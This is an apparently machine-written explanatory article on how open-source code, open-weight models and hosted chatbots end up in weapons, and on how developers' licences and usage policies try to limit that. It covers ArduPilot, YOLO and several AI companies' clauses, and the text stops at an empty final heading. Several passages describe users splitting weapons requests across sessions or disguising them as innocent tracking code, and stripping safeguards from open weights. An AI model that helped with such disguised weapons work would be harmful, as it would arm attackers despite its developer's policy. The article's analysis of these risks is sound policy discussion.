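# Commercial AI and software reused in weapons development, and how companies respond

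## How commercial software and AI models end up in weapons

Armies, defence contractors, insurgent groups and freelance engineers all build weapons partly from software written for civilian use. They use flight-control code from drone hobbyists, image-recognition models from university labs and programming help from commercial chatbots to build drones, missiles and targeting systems. Some developers knowingly sell to the military, others object, and many never learn that their work was used this way.

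Weapons production drew on civilian technology long before software. During the world wars, German makers of wind-up toys, who already mass-produced small, reliable clockwork motors, switched to making fuzes for shells and bombs. A toymaker had to convert his own factory, so he knew what he was making, but the developer of a drone autopilot may not know that someone on another continent is copying it into an attack drone. Much of the current debate is about who knows what a piece of software is used for, and who can still do anything about it.

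### Dual use and weapons development

A good, program or AI model is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. European and American law use the term in roughly this sense. The EU regulation covers items, "including software and technology", that can be used for both purposes, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a section of the export rules that the US Bureau of Industry and Security administers, includes uses in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction alongside military ones.

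Righetti and Boulanin (2026) use the term more broadly in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, applying it to anything with a good or harmless main purpose and a potentially harmful second purpose that its developers did not intend. By this definition, a camera drone used by a stalker counts. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing weapons, and it does not imply wrongdoing. As Righetti and Boulanin point out, military use is not necessarily misuse.

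Nearly all AI can be labeled dual-use. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, call civilian AI a "crossover" technology and argue that it differs from earlier ones because it improves other technologies. Commercial flight technology can make a missile fly, but it cannot help design the next missile or merge data from several sensors, as AI can. This probably overstates the novelty, since ordinary computers also spread into every sector. Still, knowing that a model is dual-use hardly helps determine whether a particular sale or download is a problem. That requires knowing what the model will ultimately be used for (the end use) and who will use it (the end user).

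Weapons development means designing, building or improving a weapon, including the software that guides or aims it. It does not include other military work, such as using a chatbot to translate manuals or plan fuel deliveries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the US company that makes the Claude models, makes a similar distinction. It counts targeting and control software as weapons work, and puts procurement and intelligence gathering for weapons programmes in a separate group.

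The line between weapons and other software is still blurry. Trusilo and Danks describe a demonstration in which Palantir, a US defence-software contractor, connected an open language model to live battlefield data and had it propose courses of action. Nobody designed the system as a weapon, but an officer could easily use it to choose between strikes.

### Why software is harder to hold back than hardware

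Nearly every drone on either side of the war in Ukraine contains materials or components from Chinese factories and refineries, according to *The Drone Supply Chain War*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. These include carbon fibre, rare-earth magnets, lithium-ion cells and certain chips. This dependence gives outsiders leverage, because a factory can cut production or a government can hold shipments at the border, and a drone maker's stock eventually runs out.

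Software is harder to control than hardware. It can be copied for free and downloaded without a customs record, and nobody can recall the copies. Export law may still cover the transfer, but there is no physical shipment to inspect. Hardware still matters because a drone needs more than code to fly. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which describes tests of how well models write drone guidance code in simulation, notes that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint for now.

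Open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and users send it requests and receive answers.

People often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Programmers can read source code and see what it does, but they cannot do this with a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. A company may also publish the weights but keep its training data private, or attach a use-restricted licence. Unlike an open-source licence, a use-restricted licence forbids listed uses such as weapons.

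In 2024, NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, examined the consequences of releasing a model's weights. Users can customise a released model for far less than it would cost to train one, and can train away its safeguards. The developer cannot see what users do with the model or withdraw their access. Removing the file from a distribution site achieves little once people share copies among themselves. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point to shut down. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which suits both a hospital with confidential records and someone who wants to avoid being monitored. However, NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands.

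Controls on hosted models are less of a barrier because open models are not far behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assumes that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public, and calls for tools that can trace harmful models in circulation.

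### Four routes into a weapon

Reuse means bringing civilian code, model weights or model output into a weapons project, with or without the developer's knowledge. It happens in four main ways.

Copying published code is the simplest way to reuse software in a weapon. An engineer downloads a public repository, modifies the code as needed and installs it. Ukrainian drone makers, for example, use Betaflight, a flight controller for multi-rotor aircraft, in kamikaze drones. Righetti and Boulanin trace the practice back almost a decade, to the Islamic State's use of commercial drones and open-source control software.

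The developers have no customer relationship with these people and usually know nothing about them. Hamill (2025), in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, quotes a co-creator of the ArduPilot autopilot who was astonished when Ukrainian drones running it struck Russian bombers. Developers further down the stack know even less. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how images from a military drone's camera may pass through OpenCV, a public computer-vision library, and then through machine-learning frameworks that depend on hundreds of other packages from contributors around the world. Each contributor can change the next version of their own package but has no control over existing copies.

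When a model's weights are open, an engineer can download the model and adapt it, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples. The language model in Palantir's demonstration came from EleutherAI, an open research group, and Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that anyone had designed it for conflict. Both the US and the Chinese military reportedly use Meta's Llama models. The developer has most influence before publication, when it decides what to release, to whom and under which licence. Afterwards, it may see how many times the model was downloaded or learn about the use from news reports. It can try to enforce the licence if it can identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction over them.

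A hosted model stays on the server, and only its output ends up in the weapon. For example, an engineer might request a control routine and paste it into a project. Such output has recently become much more useful. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that models a year earlier would not have been as good at improving drone or missile software.

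A company that hosts an AI model can inspect requests, refuse them and close accounts. Governments and United Nations panels used to investigate weapons programmes using recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic now reports finding weapons work on its own service, although users had spread it over many sessions to hide its purpose. Closing an account prevents further requests, but any code the user has already saved will still work.

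Other products reach weapons through an ordinary sale. Auterion, a company started in Zurich in 2017 to commercialise the open-source autopilot PX4, won a $50 million Pentagon contract in 2025 to supply 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukrainian drones. Such a seller knows the customer and the general purpose, and can decline the business or write limits into the contract. It may not see each use, because a force that runs the product on its own closed network may show the seller very little. Lawful-use terms let a government customer do anything the law allows, which leaves the seller no limits of its own to enforce. A product can also reach weapons through both open-source release and a sale. PX4's licence permits any use, so its outside contributors could not veto Auterion's contract.

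| Route | What the developer knows about the end use | What it can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies published code | Usually nothing, unless the use becomes news | Its own later versions, but no existing copy |
| Someone downloads and adapts open weights | Little beyond download counts and press reports | Later releases and licence claims, but not the released weights |
| Engineers use a hosted model as an assistant | What users type, which may hide the purpose | Refusals and account bans, but not code already delivered |
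| An armed force or contractor buys the product | The customer and the general purpose, often not each use | The decision to sell, the contract terms and future support |

### An invented drone and its four suppliers

A five-person workshop in a country at war could build an attack drone using a hobby autopilot from a public repository, an object-detection model that a university lab trained to count cars, and a commercial processor board from an online shop. The workshop could use a chatbot to write the code that connects these parts, and would get the explosive elsewhere. This example is hypothetical, but actors whom Anthropic caught using Claude worked with similar components. One case involved an open-source autopilot, and another involved single-board computers and a vision classifier.

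The volunteers who developed the autopilot knew nothing about the workshop and could not have stopped it from using their software. A licence clause against weapons use would have given them grounds for complaint, but they could not have identified anyone to sue. Anyone could have deleted a built-in no-fly zone, because open-source software lets users change the code.

The university lab might have noticed one download among thousands. It could have foreseen the use in a general way; Righetti and Boulanin think it is not hard to see that open software for visual navigation could serve drone strikes. It could also have withheld the weights or given them only to researchers it had vetted. Traffic engineers would then have lost a useful tool, and the workshop would probably have used another lab's detector instead.

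Only the board maker supplied a physical product, so there is an invoice, and there was a parcel that a customs officer could have opened. But the maker sold to a distributor, which sold to a shop, which sold to a private person with an ordinary address. The maker knew the distributor and could have asked where the boards were going, or refused the order. The workshop might then have paid more for a different board.

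Only the chatbot company had any contact with the builders while they worked. It could have refused a request for code to crash a drone into a truck and closed the account. But a request for code that keeps a moving car in the centre of the picture would have looked like one from a film crew. If the company worked out what the builders were making after five weeks, the workshop would still have whatever it had saved by then.

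None of the four supplied a weapon; the workshop made one by combining their products. Trusilo and Danks argue that AI developers in this position can't be compared to a hammer manufacturer, who is not to blame when someone uses a hammer in an assault. They argue that developers bear some responsibility for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did, and that the use of civilian AI in conflict is now easy to foresee. Developers can reduce this responsibility, and perhaps discharge it, by testing what their models can do in a conflict, putting a digital watermark in the weights, and monitoring and reporting military uses.

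That argument fits the chatbot company well but the autopilot volunteers poorly. The volunteers can foresee military use as well as anyone, but they have no service to monitor and no control over copies of their software. The board maker falls in between, because it can trace its boards through only the first one or two sales. Almost any supplier can foresee military use in general, but a refusal or ban has to address a particular case, and few suppliers learn of one in time.

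### Four views and five questions

People disagree about which of these suppliers should have acted, and whether any of them had a responsibility to. Many open-source advocates believe that published software should stay open to every use, and that lawmakers rather than developers should deal with harmful uses. Others want developers to forbid weapons work in their licences and usage policies, and to enforce the ban wherever they can. More hawkish voices argue that technology companies should supply their own country's armed forces, since rival states will use the same technology anyway. Those who favour public law, including export controls, reply that companies should not decide who gets weapons technology, whether for ethical or commercial reasons.

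They part on five questions:

- How much do commercial models help someone who is building a weapon?
- Can a company that hosts its model detect weapons work and stop it?
- What control remains once code or model weights are public?
- Who sets the limits when the customer is a government?
- Does one company's refusal change what gets built?

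## The view that published software should be open to every use

Many open-source advocates would say that the autopilot volunteers in the workshop example did nothing wrong, and that it would have been a mistake for their licence to ban use in weapons. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, makes the fullest case for this view. ("Free software" is an older name for much the same software as "open source", and it stresses users' freedom.) In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman (2012) calls the right to run a program for any purpose "freedom 0" and argues that no licence should limit it.

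He compares software to a pen. People write all sorts of things with pens, including orders to torture a dissident, but nobody should put up with a pen that comes with conditions on what its owner may write. A general tool has more uses than its maker could list, and a maker who could forbid some of them would hold power over other people's work. Anyone who misuses a free program, for example to commit fraud, still answers to the law, whatever the licence says.

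Stallman also doubts that a ban would work. Developers have to enforce a licence through the state, so a state that wants to torture people will ignore a clause against torture. US courts have dismissed lawsuits by torture victims on grounds of national secrecy, and he expects they would dismiss a programmer's licence claim too. A clause against weapons would have the same problem whenever a government builds the weapon.

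He specifically rejects a "no military use" clause. He condemns wars of aggression but not fighting back against them, and he has supported efforts to move armies to free software, which they can check for back doors. His practical worry is that other developers would draw the line elsewhere. If every author added the restrictions they cared about, users would have to check the licence of each component, and of the hundreds of others it depends on, before starting any task. He thinks most would give up and use proprietary software.

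Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-source body OpenUK, told Hamill that trying to stop the use of open source because of drone attacks is like banning knives after a knife attack. She thinks existing law already covers most harmful uses, and law overrides any licence. Under this view, governments may still prohibit a use, but developers may not.

### The rule against excluding fields of endeavour

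The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, has since the late 1990s required them to allow use in every field. Clause 6 of its definition says that a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", and gives business and genetic research as examples. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups. The organisation's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says that clause 6 was included because some licences kept businesses out and the organisation wanted them to join in. It does not mention weapons. A licence may remind users to obey export law, but may not itself include export restrictions.

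Bruce Perens, who drafted the definition, gave broader reasons in *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* (Perens, 1999). He described a licence from the University of California, Berkeley, that barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. He found the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but apartheid had ended by the time he wrote, and people who had acquired the program under that licence still had to attach the ban to every version they derived from it. On clause 6, he argued that software must be equally usable in an abortion clinic and by an anti-abortion group, and that such disputes belong in Congress. The South African example is a good argument against naming a particular enemy in a licence, but a weaker one against banning weapons in general, since that ban would not go out of date in the same way.

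Restrictions on use are also hard to word clearly. Meshed Insights' *No To "No Hacking" Clauses* (2017) answers a reader who wanted a licence to prohibit hacking, a word that programmers use for both clever repairs and break-ins. A company employee who saw such a clause would have to ask a manager what it meant, and the manager would probably ask a lawyer. Even if the lawyer approved the use, the delay would put people off using the program. A criminal who already risked prison would hardly worry about copyright. "Weapon" is clearer than "hacking", but a developer would still have to decide whether it covers a drone that drops food to soldiers.

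The rule's defenders accept that it allows harmful uses. Asked whether a developer can stop "evil people" from using a program, the Open Source Initiative replies: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Developers who can't accept this may publish under a licence that restricts use, but they can't properly call the result open source. Civil Software Licenses, a project whose licences exclude the defence industry, concedes that these licences probably don't qualify as open source.

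### ArduPilot and Operation Spiderweb

ArduPilot is an autopilot for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, including rovers and submarines. According to Rudra's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*, Chris Anderson, a former editor of the magazine *Wired*, built an early prototype with a Lego Mindstorms kit and launched DIYdrones.com, a website for hobbyists, in 2007. ArduPilot is named after Arduino, the hobby electronics platform used in its first boards. According to its developer site, volunteers and paid developers now write the code and release it under the GNU General Public License, version 3 or later. The licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the source code, but it doesn't restrict what the software is used for.

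On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine used drones running ArduPilot to attack Russian bomber bases, in what it called Operation Spiderweb. Pilots flew the drones remotely, and ArduPilot helped with navigation. Ukrainian agents hid the drones in wooden cabins on trucks and hired Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying. NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, puts the number of drones at 117. Ukraine targeted five bases, one of them in Siberia, 4,300 kilometres from its border. One truck caught fire before its drones could attack, and at another base the drones burned only grass.

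The Security Service of Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, and President Zelenskyy said that the attack had hit 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. US officials told Reuters that about 20 aircraft were hit, of which 10 were destroyed. Analysts counted seven wrecked bombers in satellite images of the Belaya base in Siberia, and others, including the intelligence company Jane's, counted four bombers and a transport plane at Olenya in the Arctic. The estimates of destroyed aircraft are fairly close, since one Ukrainian government body put the number at 13 or more. Most of the disagreement is about damaged aircraft, which are probably harder to spot from space than burnt-out ones. Ukraine also counted A-50 radar planes, and at least one of the two in its videos had no engines. Early coverage was less careful. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered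 by Open Source Software* stated as fact that the attack had destroyed a third of Russia's long-range bombers, and ArduPilot's co-creator Jason Short wrote that it was half.

The founders were mostly amazed. Anderson commented under footage of the attack that he had launched ArduPilot from his basement 18 years earlier, and added, "Crazy." Brock was more openly sympathetic to Ukraine. She told Hamill that Russia would have used those planes to attack and kill Ukrainians, and she hoped the publicity would bring new people to the project.

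The maintainers had known about military use for some time. In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a thread posted on the project's forum before the attack, a member of the development team called such use regrettable and acknowledged that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The team had voted some years earlier to keep the project and its core developers out of weapons work, but he wrote that it could do little more than refuse to support or advertise such projects. Other users disagreed that military use was regrettable. One defended the use of armed drones to protect civilians, and another wanted the thread closed before it became a list of ways to turn ArduPilot into a weapon.

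### What the code of conduct governs

Members of ArduPilot's development team pledge in its *Developer Code of Conduct* (2018) not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponisation of systems that use the software. They may not modify the code to support weapons, or knowingly design, test or use armed vehicles that run it. Most of the code of conduct applies only within the project or when someone represents it, but the weapons rules apply to members at all times. Maintainers can reject a contribution or ban a contributor, and they face consequences if they fail to enforce the rules in good faith.

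More recently, ArduPilot extended the pledge to AI coding assistants. Under its guidelines, these tools must never generate code for weaponisation and must refuse to help with contributions that break the code of conduct. The guidelines are a text file in the public repository, so anyone can delete the file from a private copy.

None of this binds users. A banned contributor can keep the software, change it and share it under the same licence as everyone else. An army can do the same without contacting the project. The pledge does deprive weapon builders of expert help, and they have to maintain any weapon features themselves. This was probably a minor inconvenience for a security service that spent 18 months planning one operation.

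The team's refusals can also come too late to stop others from giving advice. Someone asked the developers how well ArduPilot stood up to electronic warfare and whether anyone was testing it in Ukraine. A forum user warned that the topic was divisive but offered some general advice. A later reply on behalf of the project said that it took no part in any war and would not discuss military matters.

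A company that sells hardware can do more than a software publisher to restrict use, because it can refuse an order. Holybro makes flight controllers that work with ArduPilot, and its *Code of Conduct* rules out sales for weapons, including military drones, and sales to several embargoed countries, among them Russia. A buyer can still get around these rules by lying about the purpose or going through a reseller.

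ArduPilot's developers refuse to help with weapons, but a neighbouring open-source community actively seeks military users. ArduPilot relies on MAVLink, a separately maintained protocol that drones and ground stations use to exchange messages. The Dronecode Foundation, which looks after MAVLink, launched a working group on a military version in May 2026. Widdows (2026) reports in *Dronecode Hackathon Demonstrates Cross-Vendor MAVLink-Military Integrations* that teams from 14 companies then built seven working integrations in a two-day event at Auterion's factory in Virginia. The military version remains compatible with the civilian protocol. Both communities publish their work openly, since an open licence lets people use the software but leaves developers to decide whether to help them.

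### Whether foreseeing a use makes a developer responsible

Hardly anyone disputes that the person who builds or fires a weapon is responsible for it. The toolmaker may also be responsible, since two people can share responsibility for the same harm. Trusilo and Danks, as described earlier, hold developers partly responsible for any use they could reasonably have foreseen. By that standard, ArduPilot's maintainers could not claim in 2025 that its military use surprised them. One user in the forum thread on military use had always "cringed" at the feature for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because it could just as well drop something destructive, and he had become choosy about whom he helped.

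ArduPilot's code of conduct sets a narrower test. It forbids *knowing* support and asks developers to try to understand a project's purpose when there may be reason to think the vehicle will be a weapon. That seems fair for volunteers, who can question someone who wants their help but not someone who downloads a file. The truck drivers in Operation Spiderweb are an extreme case of helping without knowing. According to NIDS, they drove the drones to within 5 to 10 kilometres of the bases. Russian authorities detained the four surviving drivers on terrorism charges, and a Moscow court released them in September 2026 for lack of evidence that they had been involved.

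Developers who foresee only in general terms that their software could be used for harm may still have a weaker duty to think about which features they write. Stallman leaves room for such a duty when he says that developers influence what a program is good for by choosing its functions, and that they need not write any that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. In practice, this seldom settles whether to include a feature. ArduPilot's team supports search-and-rescue equipment and admits that the line between this and weapons can be thin. If the team removed the feature for dropping payloads, rescuers would lose it, but an army's programmers could put it back.

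A ban on certain uses may still deter some users, even though it cannot stop people who ignore it. In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022), the researcher David Gray Widder describes interviews with developers of an open-source deepfake tool. The developers refused to support people who used it for nonconsensual pornography and banned them from their forums, but admitted that they could not stop these people from using the software. Coraline Ada Ehmke, who campaigns for licences with ethical conditions, told Widder that companies are the more pressing concern, and that their lawyers care very much about what a licence says. Widder concludes that such licences might make some harmful uses less likely or more costly.

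Some weapon builders would ignore a licence that banned use in weapons, while others might obey it. No clause would have stopped Ukraine's security service, but a contractor with a legal department might have chosen another autopilot. A ban would therefore mainly restrict suppliers to armies that respect contracts, and would barely affect insurgents. Some developers would want a ban whatever its effect. The essay *I don't want my software to kill people* argues that people who give their work away should have the right to restrict its use, and should not have to accept that someone may kill with it.

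### When both sides use the same code

Brock told Hamill that Russia could use ArduPilot just as Ukraine had, since the open-source community makes no judgement about who uses the software. This lets the developers stay neutral in principle, but the software's effects need not be neutral. Hamill notes that cheap technology helps an outgunned army most, and a country with few long-range missiles gains more from a free autopilot than a country with a bomber fleet does. Even if both sides gained equally, each could kill more people.

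A better argument for leaving the licence open in wartime is that a ban could not easily distinguish between the sides. A clause against all weapons would forbid both Ukraine's attack on the bombers and any Russian attack on Ukrainian cities, which is Stallman's objection. A clause that named the aggressor would violate the Open Source Definition and might outlive the war, as Berkeley's ban outlived apartheid. ArduPilot's pledge does not distinguish between the sides either. The person who had asked about Ukraine replied that the Russians would probably not be troubled by the moral dilemma.

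### The creator of YOLO stops his research

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is software that finds and labels objects in images fast enough to work on live video. Joseph Redmon developed it as a graduate student at the University of Washington with his adviser, Ali Farhadi, and put the code online. Military use was a real possibility because the US Office of Naval Research partly funded the work. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) joked bitterly about this funding and argued that researchers must at least consider the harm their work might do and think of ways to reduce it. According to *Code No Evil*, a newsletter article, Redmon said in a talk that year that he was "horrified" to learn that the US Army used his algorithms to help drones track targets.

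On 20 February 2020, Joseph Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* quotes him as saying that the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore." Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports that other researchers objected. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto argued that predicting AI's effects on society is difficult and should be left to specialists, which Redmon called "a really bad argument". Kevin Zakka, a Stanford student, thought Redmon could have used his reputation to raise awareness instead, and others suggested that he work only on medical images. *Code No Evil* suggested that he might have more influence by staying in the field.

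Other developers released YOLOv4 two months after his announcement, "to the relief of many" in the field, according to Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020). Another developer had published a YOLOv5 by June, although people disputed whether it should have that name. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 201*, concluded that YOLO's creator could no longer control it.

This is good evidence that one person's departure will not stop a popular open-source project. It is weaker evidence about Redmon's argument, which concerned researchers as a group. He believed facial recognition would not get built if enough of them thought about its risks, and one departure could not test that. He did not try to withdraw what he had already published and, like ArduPilot's developers, only refused to do further work himself.

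Redmon has since returned to computer vision. According to his website, he now works at the research institute Ai2 on models for environmental and humanitarian groups, and in 2026 he spoke at a workshop on AI for peace. The code for those models is public too.

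## The view that developers should forbid weapons work in their terms

Joseph Redmon responded to the military use of his work by giving up the research. A developer can also keep working and write a ban on weapons work into the terms users must accept. Many AI companies already do this in some form, and supporters want the bans to be clear and want companies to enforce them.

Developers are often the first to learn what people try to do with their product. In *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic says it changed some of its wording because of attempts at weapons development it had observed over the previous year. Lawmakers mostly hear of such attempts when a company chooses to publish them. Companies can also change their rules faster than legislatures can change laws. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists 14 revisions since February 2021, the earliest about tweet generators and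 the latest partly about national security.

Supporters also appeal to responsibility. Trusilo and Danks hold developers partly responsible for uses they could have foreseen, and a developer has less of an excuse when prevention is easy. Adding a clause to a policy takes almost no effort, although turning away a customer means losing revenue.

A clause forbidding weapons work does little by itself, but companies base other safeguards on it. Many developers say they train their models to avoid answers that would break their policies, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a post from Stanford's centre for research on large AI models (CRFM). In this training, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the higher-rated ones. Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model listed terrorism and other crimes among the risks the training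 was meant to reduce, and Llama 2's licence forbade much the same activities.

### How a usage policy works

A usage policy is part of the contract between a company and its users. The weapons clause lists the forbidden acts and the weapons they apply to. Exceptions and penalties usually appear elsewhere in the document.

OpenAI bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" in a single line. Procurement means obtaining a weapon, so the ban would cover someone who asked ChatGPT to find a supplier of missile parts and, read literally, a hunter who asked where to buy a rifle. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, avoids this problem by forbidding only illegal purchases, sales and transfers of ordinary weapons, along with attempts to get around export controls. It bans users from acquiring chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosive devices at all.

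Both companies' terms also cover conventional weapons, but Anthropic's are more detailed. Its previous policy banned weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. That clause did not mention software, so an engineer who wrote only the steering code for an attack drone could have argued that the code was not a weapon. The current clause covers software and components for testing or operating weapons, including targeting and fire control (aiming and firing), and it separately forbids arming drones and other vehicles.

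Both companies also allow exceptions. Anthropic may agree different limits with certain government customers. OpenAI may approve a partner for a specific use after considering who the partner is, what it has promised and what safeguards apply. OpenAI requires approval for any national security, police or intelligence work, even if no weapon is involved. Anthropic says it does not exclude customers because of their industry alone, so a missile manufacturer could presumably use Claude for its payroll.

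The usual penalty is loss of access, which OpenAI lets users appeal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared Anthropic's last two policies and found that the company may now act when it suspects a violation, rather than when it learns of one. It also added milder responses, such as a warning. The lower threshold makes sense for weapons work, where a company sees requests but rarely the finished product, but more innocent customers will probably lose access too.

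### Six companies' weapons clauses

Other companies set different limits. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids content related to "weapons development, military and warfare", which it lists under illegal activities although most military work is legal. The wording closely resembles a clause that OpenAI used until January 2024. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids military uses, along with espionage, uses in nuclear industries and anything covered by ITAR, the US regulations on arms exports. The policy does not apply to Meta's newer Muse models.

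Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits users from generating content that facilitates terrorism or breaks the law. Google addresses weapons in its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, under which the chatbot should not produce guides for building them. These guidelines describe how the app should behave, whereas the other companies' clauses restrict what customers may do.

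The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) mentions neither weapons nor the military in its rules on user conduct. It forbids promoting violence or terrorism, and use for "dangerous purposes" that may seriously harm health, society or the economy. A missile project might well count as dangerous, but DeepSeek would have to decide whether it does.

| Developer | Date of the text | What it forbids | Exceptions and limits |
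|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective 20 November 2026 | Developing, procuring or using weapons, whether conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive | Case-by-case approval for particular partners |
| Anthropic | Effective 12 November 2026 | Developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons; targeting and fire-control software; arming drones; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Separate terms for certain government customers |
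| Google | 17 December 2024; Gemini guidelines undated | Facilitating terrorism or illegal acts; the Gemini app should not produce guides for building weapons | The 2024 policy covers only products that refer to it |
| Meta | Undated, for Llama 4 | Military, warfare and nuclear uses, espionage, work under US arms-export rules, guns and illegal weapons | Applies to Llama 4 only |
| Mistral AI | Effective 28 November 2025 | Content related to weapons development, the military or warfare | Excludes its open-source models and anything that runs on customers' or partners' own infrastructure |
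| DeepSeek | 27 March 2026 | Dangerous purposes, and promoting violence or terrorism, with no mention of weapons | Covers its hosted services |

Meta's and Mistral's wording is broad enough to forbid a soldier from using their models to translate a manual. Anthropic's weapons clause would allow it, and OpenAI would probably want to approve it first. DeepSeek's approach is closer to that of the open-source advocates. It describes its models in its developer platform terms as a "neutral, basic" service that makes up only part of what customers build. Mistral also names neutrality as a principle, though its ban is among the broadest.

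### How a ban reaches later users

When a company hosts its model, its terms can apply to people who have never dealt with the company. Anthropic applies its policy to resellers, businesses that build on Claude and those businesses' customers. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, tells users they may not use its AI service for weapons development or military purposes because its AI providers don't allow those uses.

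A developer that publishes a model's weights has no accounts to manage, so it has to put the ban in the licence. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are templates for such bans. The "open" version, OpenRAIL, lets anyone use, change and share the model, except for the forbidden uses listed at the end of the licence. DeepSeek based the licence for its earlier models on OpenRAIL. ConductAtlas' *Use-Based Restrictions (Attachment A)* lists eleven forbidden categories in DeepSeek's licence, including military applications.

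Suppose a laboratory publishes an image model under such a licence, and a start-up trains it further to recognise vehicles. According to DeepSeek's guide to its licence, the start-up could keep its changes secret, unlike under the GNU licence that ArduPilot uses, and could choose its own licence for the new model. But that licence would have to include at least the laboratory's list of forbidden uses, so a drone maker that got the model from the start-up would have to accept the laboratory's ban without having dealt with the laboratory. If the start-up left the list out, it would be in breach, but the drone maker might never learn of the ban.

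Meta does something similar with two documents. Its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow the separate use policy and to include a notice of the licence with every copy they pass on. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a set of medical models, also forbids users to let anyone else misuse the models or versions derived from them. A hospital software company that shared an adapted model would therefore have some duty to consider who received it.

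Many open-source developers reject these licences for breaking the Open Source Definition's rule against excluding fields of endeavour. The bans also pose a practical problem, because each new version must keep all the earlier restrictions and its author may add more. Perens made the same complaint about Berkeley's ban on use by the South African police.

DeepSeek's guide also shows how easily the terms confuse people. It describes the models as open source and allows their use for "any lawful purpose", which would include much military work, but then explains that the licence forbids certain uses. DeepSeek avoided this problem with its R1 model, which it released in January 2025 under the MIT licence. That licence allows any use, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *DeepSeek* (2025), so a weapons developer who had respected the earlier ban could switch to R1, a more capable model.

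### Five products that test the wording

None of these companies specifically forbids a general object tracker, such as code that keeps a moving car in the middle of the picture. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses forbid the same code if the user wants it for a weapon, so each company has to judge the purpose as well as the code. A student who published a tracker that an army later copied would not have broken either rule. Anthropic separately forbids tracking people without their consent, so a tracker that followed a pedestrian could break its policy even if no weapon were involved.

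A flight simulator might be a game, a training course for airline pilots or a way to test a drone's guidance program. Anthropic clearly forbids the guidance tests, because its clause covers software for testing weapons. The game is presumably allowed, even if it includes missiles. The clause is less clear about a simulator in which air force pilots practise bombing, since nobody tests or fires a real weapon. Meta's and Mistral's bans on military uses would forbid this simulator.

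Mine clearance saves lives, but a robot that does it may still fit a policy's description of a weapon. A robot that only finds mines should be acceptable to OpenAI and Anthropic. However, deminers often destroy a mine in place by setting off a charge beside it. A robot built to place the charge would handle explosives and deliver "destructive force", which Anthropic's clause forbids if read literally, though the company surely did not intend this. OpenAI's wording causes less trouble, because clearing a mine is not developing, procuring or using a weapon. Meta's policy might allow a charity, but not army engineers, to run the same robot.

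Air-defence software is the hardest case for supporters of a ban. A program that aims interceptors at incoming drones may protect a city without killing anyone, but it is still fire-control software. Anthropic's clause does not distinguish between attack and defence. Its previous wording left slightly more room for argument, because a system that only destroys uncrewed drones is not designed to take human life. An app that warns residents of an attack is not a weapon, even if it uses the same radar data, but OpenAI would probably still require approval if a defence ministry ran it.

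A company might use Claude to write code for a drone that inspects bridges, and sell the drone to an army two years later. The company did not break the weapons clause when it wrote the code. If the army's engineers use Claude to fit a bomb to the drone, they break the clause, because it covers "retrofitted hardware". If they do the work without Claude, it is hard to see who has broken the policy. If the drone relies on Claude while it flies, however, the army is an end user and the policy applies to it directly. And if the drone carries a copy of a model with a use-restricted licence, the licence's ban still applies.

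OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to train competing models, even if someone collects the output for other reasons and supplies it for training later. Its rule on weapons has no similar provision for later reuse.

### Objections to private bans

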